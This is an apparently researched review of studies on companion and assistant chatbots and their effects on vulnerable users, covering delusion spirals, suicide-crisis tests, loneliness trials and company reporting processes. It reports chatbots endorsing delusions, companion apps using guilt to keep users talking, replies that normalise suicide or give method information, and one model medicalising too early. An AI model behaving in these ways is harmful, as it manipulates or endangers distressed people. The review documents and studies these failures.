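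Grok 4.1 Fast had an average risk score of 1.91 across all conditions, compared with 1.60 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 1.51 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-4o changed most with the history. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with none to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. GPT-4o said it had no emotions when asked about consciousness with no history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" with the full history.

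GPT-4o's safeguards only partly worked in its reply about medication. With the full history, it still advised Lee to talk to the doctor who prescribed his mood stabilisers. But it no longer considered why he might say that the drugs dulled his perception of the simulation. It accepted the claim and offered to help him log the signals he received without them. GPT-4o was also the least warm of the five models and only mildly flattering, so a chatbot can accept a user's delusion without being effusive.

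Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the conversation history grew. In some replies they used the relationship to help, taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of direction would not feel like a betrayal. A long history therefore does not necessarily make a model worse, and much depends on whether the model continues the history or treats it as evidence that the user is ill. The study used one conversation and mostly a single reply for each combination, so the gap between the two groups of models is more reliable than any individual score.

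Newer models could still respond worse after a longer history when tested on real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of about 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models answer the same user messages. When they added 350 earlier messages before a stretch, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 supported delusions more often as the history grew, although its predecessor GPT-5.2 had improved with Lee's history. *AI Psychosis* (2026) also found that long simulated conversations could increase delusional language.

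One possible reason for the difference is that Lee's conversation was written to escalate, so each turn added evidence of illness. Hundreds of messages from a real person probably include much that isn't a sign of illness, which makes the warning signs easier to miss. Neither team tested this explanation.

### False beliefs that both sides strengthen

A chatbot that continues a delusional conversation also gives the user something new to respond to. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this feedback in 390,447 messages from 19 people, most of them members of the Human Line Project support group. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

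The researchers then built a statistical model of who influenced whom. For a user's next message it has the form

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ that of the user's own. Each z jumps when a delusional message appears and then decays with every turn at a rate the model estimates. The two β values determine how much that influence matters. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message.

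| Whose delusional messages influence whose | Strength at first (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence over the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot's on the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's on the user's own | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's on the chatbot's own | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it exceeded the user's effect after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself has the largest figure in the last column, an average of 1.09, which corresponds to roughly tripling the odds that its next message would be delusional.

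In these logs, the chatbots tended to carry on with what they had already written, which suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that was only flattering the user would drop a delusion soon after the user did. Consistency is normally useful, and engineers work to improve it, but after one bad reply it makes another more likely. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover from a mistake as well as whether it avoids making one.

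The team tested whether the chatbots influenced the users by removing that path from the model, and the fit became clearly worse. But with so many messages, even a modest improvement would pass a significance test. The method also shows only that one kind of message helps to predict another. If a user stopped sleeping and grew more deluded over a weekend, the chatbot's messages could predict the user's later ones without having caused them. All 19 people had experienced severe episodes and chose to donate their logs, so the sample contains nobody who raised a strange idea, got a strange answer and lost interest. Some of the conversations seem to have begun as roleplay or fiction that the user came to believe, as was happening with Captain Ilse's sentry.

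### Keeping the user in the conversation

Companies that depend on subscriptions or attention have a reason to prefer long conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people wrote up to 14 times as much after a manipulative reply to their goodbye as after an ordinary one. They continued mostly out of curiosity and anger, and did not enjoy the extra conversation more.

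This is good evidence that the tactics work, but not that a company asked for them. A model trained on many love stories can produce a wounded "leaving already?" without being instructed to. If the company then keeps whichever version of the chatbot holds people longest, it will tend to keep the guilt-inducing replies too. The effect on a lonely user who is logging off to sleep or call a friend is the same whether or not the company intended it.

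Affection can also prolong a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from the same project as Mehta's data. In those logs, when users expressed attachment or called the chatbot sentient, it often made similar claims in return. Much longer conversations followed, according to Nicholls and colleagues' account of the findings. Attached people talk more anyway, so it is hard to know how much the replies contributed.

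In the Singaporean test, Grok 4.3 told a widow who had wished for death that she could come back at any time, "even at 3 in the morning", and made a point of not suggesting a doctor. Liao and colleagues count such replies as displacing human connection. They blame the companion apps' failures largely on designs that maximise engagement, but concede that their data cannot separate the effects of design from those of training or instructions. Grok's behaviour is hard to explain this way, because it is a general assistant, tested in its default mode, and it displaced human connection more often than any of the companion chatbots.

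### Which products failed, and when

The same test gives the most direct comparison of products now available. Liao and colleagues collected 120 conversations with each of eight chatbots, 960 in all, through the chatbots' public interfaces. The table gives the share of conversations with five or more red flags, and how often per conversation the chatbot substituted itself for professional care.

| Chatbot | Five or more red flags | Replaced professional care: suicidal thoughts | Replaced professional care: suicide plan |
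|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% | 2.18 | 5.47 |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 2.42 | 6.73 |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 2.40 | 5.05 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 1.48 | 5.02 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 1.07 | 5.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The worst products did worse when users were in more danger. Replika averaged 6.0 red flags per conversation with users who had suicidal thoughts and 18.0 with users who had a plan. The share of Grok's conversations with five or more red flags rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. In 170 of the companion apps' 240 conversations about a plan, the chatbot showed at least one of the three most dangerous behaviours: making suicide seem normal or attractive, moving the user closer to acting, and giving information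 about methods. Replika replied "Rest when you're ready" to a simulated user who said she was about to act.

The companion apps made a crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of those about a suicide plan, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the general assistants, including Grok. Even the two safest assistants had at least one red flag in nearly half of their conversations.

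These numbers depend on GPT-5.4's judgement. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their review did not check GPT-5.4's labels, and an OpenAI model was judging an OpenAI product. Talk of a plan is also more explicit, which may make the judge stricter. The choice of judge could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the difference between either of them and Character.AI is probably too large to explain this way. The simulated users also sometimes wrote in Singlish, Singapore's everyday mix of English and other languages, so the rates may not carry over to other countries.

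Delusions are harder for chatbots to spot because no single message has to be alarming. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The user starts out stressed, isolated and short of sleep, then grows suspicious of technology and ends up psychotic, with delusions that involve the chatbot. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the conversation as a sign of a possible mental-health problem.

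Claude Haiku 4.5 named what was wrong on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant took until day 7 and GPT-5.1 Thinking until day 14. GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four older Claude models took between 21 and 26 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 never named it. Those four offered more and more emotional support over the month, so they were apparently responding to the user's distress without saying what was wrong.

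Intervening earlier was not always better. The researchers criticise Haiku 4.5 for "premature medicalization" because on day 3 it was already telling the user to stop talking to it, though he had described only mild oddities. A tired person who got that answer might reasonably decide the chatbot was useless and look for a more agreeable one.

Recognising the problem was also not enough to make the chatbots respond safely. Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually settled on a clinical view of the user, yet neither ever advised him to take a break from the chatbot. In Liao's test, Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still collected five or more red flags in 82.5%. However, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives an example in which the model responded more safely when it first had to identify the user's delusional beliefs. The user, a simulated former teacher, was convinced that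 she alone could save her mother and announced that she would take her mother out of a medical facility against medical advice. That is one selected example, but it fits with the other results if recognition helps only when the model also has instructions or training about what to do next.

Newer and larger models do not reliably do better. In the conversations that Moore and colleagues replayed, GPT-4-turbo showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief, in 32.3% of replies. The newer GPT-4o did so in 50.3%, but GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed these behaviours in 64.1% of replies, compared with 56.0% for the smaller Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 made relational claims, such as expressing affection, about twice as often as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

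These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they should not be read as everyday failure rates, because the researchers chose stretches of conversation in which a chatbot had already behaved badly. This selection can make a large difference. Of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o wrote, 86.2% were delusional by this measure, but the figure fell to 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same messages.

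In 2025, Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Replika and Nomi and rated social companion apps as a class "Unacceptable", the same rating it gave Wysa. Its ratings are expert judgements about whether children should use a product at all. They are useful to parents, but they do not measure how often a product fails.

### What a scripted test misses

A weakness of most of these tests is that the chatbot's replies don't affect what the user says next. Sterna's user sends the same message on day 4 whether the chatbot has soothed him, encouraged him or told him to see a doctor. Moore and colleagues used real people's messages, but they discarded each new reply after scoring it and took the next message from the original log. Their method can show that GPT-5.4 would have written a better reply, but not whether the person would have listened to it.

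| Study | Who the user is | Whether the user reacts to the replies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterna and colleagues | A fixed script | No | 30 messages |
| Nicholls and colleagues | A researcher playing a role | No | Up to 116 turns of history, then one reply |
| Liao and colleagues | An AI model playing six people | Yes | 20 turns |
| Moore and colleagues | Real people's saved messages | No | About 20 messages, with 350 more in one comparison |
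| Chu and colleagues | Real people | Yes | Up to four weeks |

Conversation length matters because harmful use is so uneven. The logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* contain about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few very long conversations must account for much of the total. A 20-turn test resembles a typical conversation in these logs, but it shows little of what happens in the long ones, where these users spent most of their time.

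*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the last study in the table, analysed about 47,000 turns from real conversations. Some were donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and the rest came from 110 volunteers who talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The team sorted users' messages into five kinds, such as distress about an event or distress from within, and replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to answer each kind of message in each way, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain observed behaviour. Simple frequency counts predicted replies almost as well overall, so the results can be read as frequencies.

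When users disclosed inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of response, probably because the donated conversations involved 112 different characters.

Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions. For inner distress, the decline was about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points from the first week to the last. Instead of asking some of those questions, it set limits or referred people elsewhere, and it seldom challenged what they said. The researchers measured no change in the users' messages that would explain the decline. A test confined to the first week would have missed it. The study recorded the kinds of reply but not how users fared afterwards, so it is unknown whether the decline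 hurt anyone.

Replika looks much better here than in the Singaporean test, but both results could be right. Most distress is not a suicidal crisis, and people may not donate their worst conversations. Chu and colleagues also excluded roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity, which removes some of the cases where fiction and intention are hardest to tell apart. Their categories cover the kind of reply a chatbot gave but not whether it was safe, so "Rest when you're ready" would probably have counted as caring.

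## Do the chatbots cause the harm, or do people already at risk turn to them?

Tests of a chatbot's replies show what a distressed person might read, but not how it affects them. People who use chatbots for companionship tend to report lower well-being than other users. The chatbot may be making them worse, or people who are already lonely or ill may seek it out. Both may also happen together, if a lonely person turns to the chatbot, sees less of their friends, becomes lonelier and turns to it more.

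| Explanation | What it predicts | Design that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the decline | People get worse after they start, even if they were well before | A trial that assigns people at random to a chatbot or to something else |
| Distressed people seek it out | Poor mental health comes first, and chatbot use makes no further difference | Repeated surveys of the same people, ideally from before they start |
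| Each feeds the other | Loneliness predicts later use, and use predicts later loneliness | Repeated surveys to find the loop, and a trial to confirm the chatbot's part in it |

Researchers cannot tell these three explanations apart with a single survey, because all three predict that people using chatbots for companionship will be lonelier than average at any given time. Outside events make even the repeated surveys hard to interpret. Someone whose marriage ends may become lonely and download a companion app in the same month, even though neither caused the other.

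### Surveys of people who already use them

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and measured their well-being with six questions, on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from other people. Users whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship scored lower than people who used them just as intensively for other reasons (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The coefficient was −0.32 when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of the relationship, and −0.27 when they identified it from donated chats.

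In the full sample, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but this link disappeared among the 237 who donated their chats. The link between companionship and low well-being looked stronger in people who used chatbots intensively or told them a lot about themselves, but only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots. Only about 130 people gave companionship as their main reason, so that result needs repeating.

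People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, as we would expect if people already at risk turn to chatbots. Using a chatbot for companionship did not seem to make up for having fewer close relationships. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, and they acknowledge that they cannot establish whether the smaller social circle or the chatbot use came first. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement of the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), mentions only the possibility that the chatbots cause harm.

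Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and could explain about half of the variation in their loneliness. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. The factors they identified included neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network, and problematic use. A person's neuroticism probably came before the chatbot, but the chatbot may have partly caused the problematic use, so this survey doesn't settle the direction of cause either.

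### Following the same people for a year

Two studies from 2026 each followed their participants over time. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again, on average a year later. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. Among the rest, use was fairly stable, and people who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they had used them for that before.

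Intensive use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later (−0.03, indistinguishable from zero). But the two were linked indirectly, because intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who were using chatbots intensively at the second survey tended to have lower well-being. Multiplying the two steps gives −0.03 standard deviations. The equivalent figures for companionship use and self-disclosure were both −0.02. These effects are so small that a user who started out well above average in intensity would not notice them.

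Only the first of those two steps links an earlier measurement to a later one. The second compares chatbot use and well-being at the same time, so a bad year could explain the link between them. The study's explanation for the link has the same weakness. More engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and the researchers suggest that chatbots displaced human company. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey. A user whose closest friend moved away between the surveys, and who then started talking to a chatbot every evening, would fit the same pattern.

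The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who came back had been less happy at the start, and had used chatbots less intensively, than those who did not. The researchers corrected for differences they had measured, but could not correct for any others.

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Repeated surveys let researchers check whether changes in social chatbot use come before changes in loneliness, or the reverse. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four times, and between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially at any one survey, as Hedrih (2026) reported in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study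 finds*.

The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, the link ran in both directions. Isolated people used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. With a broader and steadier measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Only the finding that lonely people turn to chatbots held up on both measures.

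Folk and Dunn used breakups to partly test whether outside events could fully explain the findings. People felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said only that turning to AI for companionship can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness.

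### When chance decides who talks to what

A randomised trial avoids the problem that people already at risk may seek out chatbots, but only for what the researchers randomise. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The people who talked with the chatbot most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less than the others, but the researchers had not randomised how much each person talked with it.

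The link between loneliness and time spent talking is a correlation, although it comes from an experiment. Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more. Everyone also used a chatbot, so the trial could compare text with voice but could not show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was better or worse than none.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. They point out that most earlier trials lacked such a comparison group. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

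In the Replika group, those who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way felt that it had a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family. But the scale measured only the size of the effect, not its direction, so someone who said Replika had greatly helped a friendship scored the same as someone who said it had greatly harmed one.

The largest trial is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers altered the internal calculations of an openly available model to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal assistant to a "relationship-seeking" one that joked, expressed feelings and talked as though it had a life of its own. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with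 one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, and the researchers also chose at random whether they discussed emotional topics or politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

| Outcome after or during the month | Relationship-seeking versions minus distant ones | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool (0–100) | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
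| Intending to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The intervals for health are narrow, so the trial is good evidence that using a friendlier chatbot for a month neither helps nor harms the average adult much. Talking about feelings instead of politics left people with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 standard deviations), but this may reflect a missed benefit more than harm. People who discussed politics all month did slightly better than people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed their feelings did about the same. This comparison is weaker than the ones in the table because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups.

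Attachment grew even though health did not change. People in the relationship-seeking groups felt sadder when their conversations ended, although the chatbot's early lead in how engaging people found it shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a combination that researchers associate with addiction. This pattern appeared in roughly 25 in 100 people who had a relationship-seeking version and 21 in 100 who had a distant one, or about one extra person in every 23. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one extra person in every 11.

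This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's design can cause something resembling dependence, but it does not show that the design causes harm. The researchers identified people with this pattern from four weekly ratings of sadness and a month of ratings after each conversation. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so someone who had become a little bored with it but was sorry to see the study end could have been counted as showing the pattern. The effect on attachment was greatest at a moderate setting, not the most extreme one, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that setting.

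### Evidence that companions help

The evidence of benefit also comes from experiments. Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on manipulative goodbyes, reported with colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, adds that the relief also appeared over a week and came largely from "feeling heard".

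These findings are compatible with the same companies using guilt to keep people talking, since a conversation can make someone feel better even if the app makes it hard to leave. De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots aimed at the elderly or the young would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

A two-week Canadian trial had a less encouraging result. In Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, 296 first-term university students either texted another student chosen at random, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Li's team had designed Sam to be as supportive as possible, using research on what makes relationships work. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness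 fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal.

The human group had some advantages. Its members had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, according to the same review. Unlike strangers in an online experiment, fellow first-year students might also later meet for lunch. The result may therefore reflect the value of meeting people in one's first term as much as the weakness of chatbots. For a housebound person with nobody to text, the comparison with the journal is more relevant, and the chatbot showed no advantage over it.

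The review also describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without one. This is encouraging, but people often report feeling better just because they know they were given something meant to help. None of these experiments shows how a companion affects someone in a crisis.

The evidence that chatbots help people in a suicidal crisis is mostly users' own accounts. Some people say that a chatbot stopped them from attempting suicide. This is plausible, because suicidal crises often pass, and a chatbot that keeps someone talking through the night could save a life even if it isn't a good therapist. Many people could not have reached anyone else at that hour, or would have been too ashamed to try.

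But a person who survived a crisis cannot know what would have happened without the chatbot. Most people who consider suicide on a given night do not attempt it, and some of those who credit the chatbot would have lived anyway. The surveys also miss anyone who died despite using it. Bereaved parents, likewise, cannot know what their child would have done without the app, so it would be inconsistent to accept one set of accounts as proof and dismiss the other as anecdote. Both kinds of account could also be true of the same product, and even of the same user, who might get through a crisis with a chatbot's help and then spend the next year avoiding other people.

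### Reddit posts and signs of addiction

Some researchers have looked for dependence in what users write about their own lives. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions, more than half of them from r/replika. They used the language model Llama 3.3 to find passages describing an exchange between a person and a chatbot, and it found 8,207, about one for every 30 posts.

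For each exchange, the model decided what role the chatbot was playing, which benefits and harms the user described, and whether there were signs of addiction. The researchers then grouped the roles into ten. Friends (36%) and romantic partners (31%) were the most common, and coaches made up 13%. The signs came from a standard description of behavioural addiction, which has six components:

- the activity dominates a person's thoughts
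- they use it to change their mood
- they need more of it over time
- they feel distress without it
- it damages relationships, work or other goals
- they try to stop and fail

Using the chatbot to change one's mood was the most common sign overall, and the model detected it in 38% of exchanges with chatbots playing romantic partners. Surprisingly, damage to the rest of the user's life appeared in 25% of exchanges with coaches, compared with 19% for "guardians", which warn users away from harmful behaviour, and 17% for friends. If this difference is real, it matters for how companies and regulators rank the risks, because a coach seems safer to talk to than a romantic partner.

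A more ordinary explanation for the gap between coaches and friends is that people usually want a coach because something is going wrong, so posts about coaching will mention failing relationships and missed goals whether or not the chatbot contributed. Llama 3.3 had to classify from a short passage whether the chatbot had caused the trouble or was helping with it. Its labels for addiction signs matched those of human annotators 80% of the time in a sample of 40 exchanges. An error rate of one in five could produce much of the gap if the mistakes were concentrated in posts about work and relationships.

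The researchers also defined signs of addiction broadly. One user wrote that she had sent her companion a picture of a burrito and was now "blushing and squirming" and unable to concentrate at work. The researchers give this as an example of two signs of addiction, but it could equally describe an enjoyable flirtation. People also use music to improve their mood, so using a chatbot that way does not by itself show addiction. A clinician would want to know whether the person could stop.

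As with the Replika screenshots, these are only the experiences that people chose to post. Agarwal and colleagues kept only popular posts from the very large Character.AI community, and this probably favoured dramatic ones. One person could also contribute many exchanges.

The posts can support a safety signal, meaning a pattern that justifies investigation without proving cause or showing how common the harm is. Some users of coaching chatbots describe damage to the rest of their lives, and a researcher planning a trial of such a product would be wise to measure it. The posts cannot show that coaching chatbots are more addictive than romantic ones, or that any of these users were addicted. The researchers describe the signs as inferred, not diagnosed. The same exchanges contained slightly more descriptions of benefits (11,245) than of harms (10,852), and in one of them a user with an eating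 disorder credited a companion with encouraging them to eat and keep taking their medication.

### How an average of zero can hide severe harm

Most of the trials found average effects on health close to zero, while families describe deaths. Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion chatbot, and researchers measure their well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. For 980 of them, the chatbot is mildly pleasant and raises each person's score by 1 point. The other 20 become dependent or deluded, and each loses 49 points. The gains and losses both total 980 points, so the average change is zero, even though one person in 50 has gone from an ordinary life to something like a serious illness.

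Checking the spread of scores as well as the average would not help the researchers much. If scores normally have a standard deviation of 20, the 20 disasters would raise it only to about 21. To find them, the researchers would have to decide in advance to count the people who got much worse, as Kirk and colleagues did for a milder outcome when they counted people with a pattern of dependence. An average of zero could also hide slight harm to most users and an enormous benefit to a few, including people whom a chatbot kept alive.

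The trials also mostly tested a different kind of use from the one families describe. A typical participant was an adult who talked with a chatbot for around ten minutes a day for a few weeks, knowing that researchers were watching. Sewell Setzer was 14 and had been using Character.AI for ten months. Even a trial whose findings are sound for its own participants can provide little information about a boy like him.

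Deaths are even harder to study because they are so rare. If a chatbot doubled a yearly suicide rate of 15 per 100,000 people, which is close to the US rate, researchers running a four-week trial with 1,000 people in each group should expect about 0.01 deaths in the group without the chatbot and 0.02 in the group with it. They would almost certainly see no deaths in either group, as they would if the chatbot were harmless or halved the risk. With no deaths among 1,000 people, they could statistically rule out only a risk above about 3 in 1,000 for the month, which is more than 200 times the ordinary rate.

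Researchers would need roughly 157,000 people in each group for a full year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in suicides, or about 2 million in each group for a four-week trial. Recruiting that many people would be difficult. Researchers would also be ethically obliged to step in if they saw a participant becoming suicidal, which would prevent the outcome the trial was meant to count.

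## What happens when a customer reports a problem to the company?

Trials are too small to catch the rarest and worst outcomes of chatbot use, so a company may first hear of one from a customer. Companies publicly explain how to report a problem, but they disclose much less about how they sort, grade and count reports. Most of the evidence about those steps comes from former employees, journalists and lawsuits, so it over-represents cases that went badly.

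### From the report button to the reply

In an invented case, a father looks at his 15-year-old daughter's phone and finds that a roleplay character called Coach Max has been praising her for eating less. He wants to tell the company.

A customer first has to find the right way to report the problem. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT users tap the thumbs-down under a message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form. The roleplay app CHAI lets users report either a character or a single message, and promises that reports are anonymous. JanitorAI's *FAQ* lists a report button on each character's page, an email address and an automated assistant. Users of the assistant must click "Get Me To A Human!" before they can describe the problem. A business with a large contract may be able to call an account manager instead.

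These routes work best for someone who has the conversation open and knows how the service works. The French model maker Mistral AI, for example, requires the full web address of the content. It also asks for a description, an explanation of how the content breaks the law or the rules, and normally a name and email address. The father may have only a photograph of his daughter's screen, and if he deletes her account, he may delete the evidence too.

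The company next sorts the reports. The category a user picks presumably decides which team gets the report, but companies publish little about this. A large service has to do some of the sorting automatically. If it received 20,000 reports a day and each took a person five minutes, it would need about 240 people working seven-hour days just to read them. But software could misfile a report such as "this character is giving my daughter diet tips" as a complaint about character quality.

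A person or program then has to decide how urgent the report is. A sensible grade would depend on how badly and how soon someone could be hurt, and how many other users could get the same reply. There is little documentation of whether companies grade reports this way. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' policies, found no report categories, response times or escalation steps in the overview of Character.AI's Safety Center. The company may still have an internal procedure, but a parent can't tell what it is or whether anyone followed it.

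Some companies do promise human review. Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* says reports about the game's AI characters go "to our teams for review". OpenAI's help page says a Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, but the stated aim is to stop ChatGPT relying on unreliable sources, so this would not help the father much.

How much of the conversation the reviewer reads also matters. Coach Max's latest message might be "so proud of you today", which seems harmless unless the reviewer looks back three weeks. But reading everything is often impossible. One conversation discussed below ran to more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Companies rarely explain how reviewers choose an excerpt.

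If the reviewer agrees that something is wrong, the company has several options. Closing the daughter's account would end her conversations but leave Coach Max available to everyone else. Removing the character is quick, and Character.AI has removed characters before. Internet Matters reports that the company deleted chatbots imitating real people after being alerted to them. The company also said it had removed Disney's characters after the studio made a legal demand, according to a press report cited in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI.

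Disney's complaint was easy to resolve because the characters themselves were the problem. Removing Coach Max would be less effective, because its creator could write a replacement in minutes that would run on the same model. A stricter filter would cover every character on the service, but it might also block conversations about recovering from an eating disorder. Retraining the model could fix the cause of the problem, but it takes longer.

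The father may never learn which of these the company chose. Tappytoon's *How can I report a message in the Character Chat?*, a help page from a digital comics service, says that feedback "will be taken into account" but does not promise a reply. A company may have good reasons to say little, such as protecting another user's privacy, but if it says nothing, the father can't tell whether it fixed the problem or ignored him.

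Finally, the company needs a record that lets it count similar reports. If it files the father's report under eating disorders, another parent's under bullying and a third customer's under refunds, nobody will notice that all three problems began after the same model update. NEDA seems to have had this difficulty with Tessa, whose answers it fixed one complaint at a time. Chatbot companies have also documented little about how they link related reports.

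### What reports miss and what monitoring misses

Companies can also run classifiers over conversations to look for problems without waiting for a complaint. The classifiers and customers' reports tend to miss different problems.

| Situation | Customer reports | Automatic monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| A character insults a user, who is upset | Good chance of a report | Finds it if a classifier looks for insults |
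| A user has asked for a cruel diet coach and likes it | Report unlikely | May find it, but could mistake it for fiction |
| A user and a chatbot share a delusion | Report unlikely until the user recovers | May miss it if each message looks harmless |
| A child tells only the chatbot about suicidal thoughts | No report until somebody finds the messages | Could find it the same day |
| A user has stopped seeing friends | Family may report it, usually late | Sees only the hours of use |

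The fourth row covers Kentucky's allegations about Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. Citing the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, the Kentucky Attorney General says that Peralta told Character.AI chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never notified her parents or sought help. If so, a better report button would not have helped, because the people who might have used it didn't know what she had told the chatbots.

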